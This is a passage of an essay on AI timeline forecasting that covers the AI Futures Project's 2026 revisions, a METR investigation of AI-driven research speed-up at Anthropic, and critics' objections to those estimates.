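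About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier again, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and admitted that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", including doubt about how long a horizon to require. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers, and preferred the second.

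In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions with what had happened. They found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the events that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

But that average combined very different results. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that revenue was at 80% of its predicted level, while AI's speed-up of research was at only 17%. The speed-up matters more to the story because it drives AI from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Revenue has since exceeded the prediction.

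### The November 2026 update

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, for which it had spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data and interviewing employees. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the results. A combined score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year, but since October 2025 it had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of estimating how hard the test questions were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

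METR guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which was 0.9 times the historical rate. AI alone would therefore have raised progress to about 1.7 times that rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, the speed-up from AI had been far behind it.

Less than three months before, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Kokotajlo had also put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher, the project's term for AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, before 2029. All the update's forecasters now thought this likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

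They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

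The full model gives the earliest date, but also has the oddest basis. Fewer than 400 of every 10,000 runs would match the new figure. Keeping only those runs is a correct way to learn from a surprise if the model is sound, but if the surprise happened because the model left something out, they may match the figure for the wrong reasons. The project looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

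The three simpler methods mostly continue recent trends and don't include further acceleration from AI. They still give dates in 2027 or 2028, so most of the change in the forecast depends on whether METR's figures are right and the trends will continue, not on the model's more speculative parts.

### What the critics dispute

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the size of the speed-up, though he had at first largely agreed with METR. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the main explanation, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. Companies have good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when AI makes their researchers more productive. He calculates that doubling it relative to the trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold, even if AI helped no more than before.

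He also doubted employees' reports that AI made their own work up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculated that this implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

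METR's estimates allow a wide range for how much AI has sped up progress. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for half of the extra speed, AI has added 15% to the historical rate. If progress is 2.8 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI has added more than 140%. The public version of the report leaves out the evidence on computing power used for training, so outsiders can't check an important step.

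Another criticism concerns the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in the *AI 2027* forecast were more than 110 times as long as those in the companies' data. That is nearly seven doublings, so if task length doubled every four months, closing the gap would take over two years. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

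*AI 2027* predicted far too much progress in the length of real tasks AI can do, somewhat too much on most measurements, and too little in AI's effect on research at one company. These results are hard to reconcile. AI may speed up research by doing many short tasks very well, in which case task length, which the models relied on, was a poor measure of what matters. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

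METR's evidence is about AI research, so even if METR is right, it doesn't settle how soon AI could do other skilled work. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually doubt that automating AI research would soon produce AI that surpasses experts in every field, because of obstacles such as collecting data outside AI research. Similarly, in *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI would soon take over AI research, but only moderately more likely that this would lead to ever faster progress.

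### Learning or fragility

Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they get new evidence, but a revision whose direction was predictable suggests that the forecaster should have made it sooner. If Kokotajlo had known in August that he would shorten his median timeline in November, he should have shortened it in August. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, since the companies had been describing the speed-up all along. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

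The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later once and then earlier three times. Four revisions are too few to show a bias, and forecasters who only wanted to defend their famous story would be unlikely to have moved their dates later in December 2025. The group published its model's settings, scored its own predictions and said when the model had given a low probability to what happened. Others can therefore see which assumptions changed, which would be impossible with a forecast based on intuition.

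In December the project moved its dates later, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less. Eleven months later it moved them earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research more. This is more worrying because the model was very sensitive to the size of that speedup, and until November nobody had a good measurement of it. Bio Anchors had the same weakness with algorithms. Both models gave precise-looking dates that one poorly known input could move by years.

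It took about five years of data to show that Cotra's rate was much too low, while the AI Futures Project learned within three months that its August forecast had missed a large change. Frequent measurements make a sensitive model more useful, as long as its users don't treat each new predicted date as more certain than the last.

The new forecasts also allow the kind of test that Tetlock's results suggest is needed, because the full model and the simple trends now disagree. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement gives July or September 2027, while the full model gives February, because in that model AI keeps speeding up progress. Barring a deliberate slowdown, which would invalidate the test, the simple trend will have done better if Anthropic's score keeps rising by about 29 points a year. If the score rises much faster and METR can trace the change to AI's own work, the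 mechanism will have predicted something that the trend did not.
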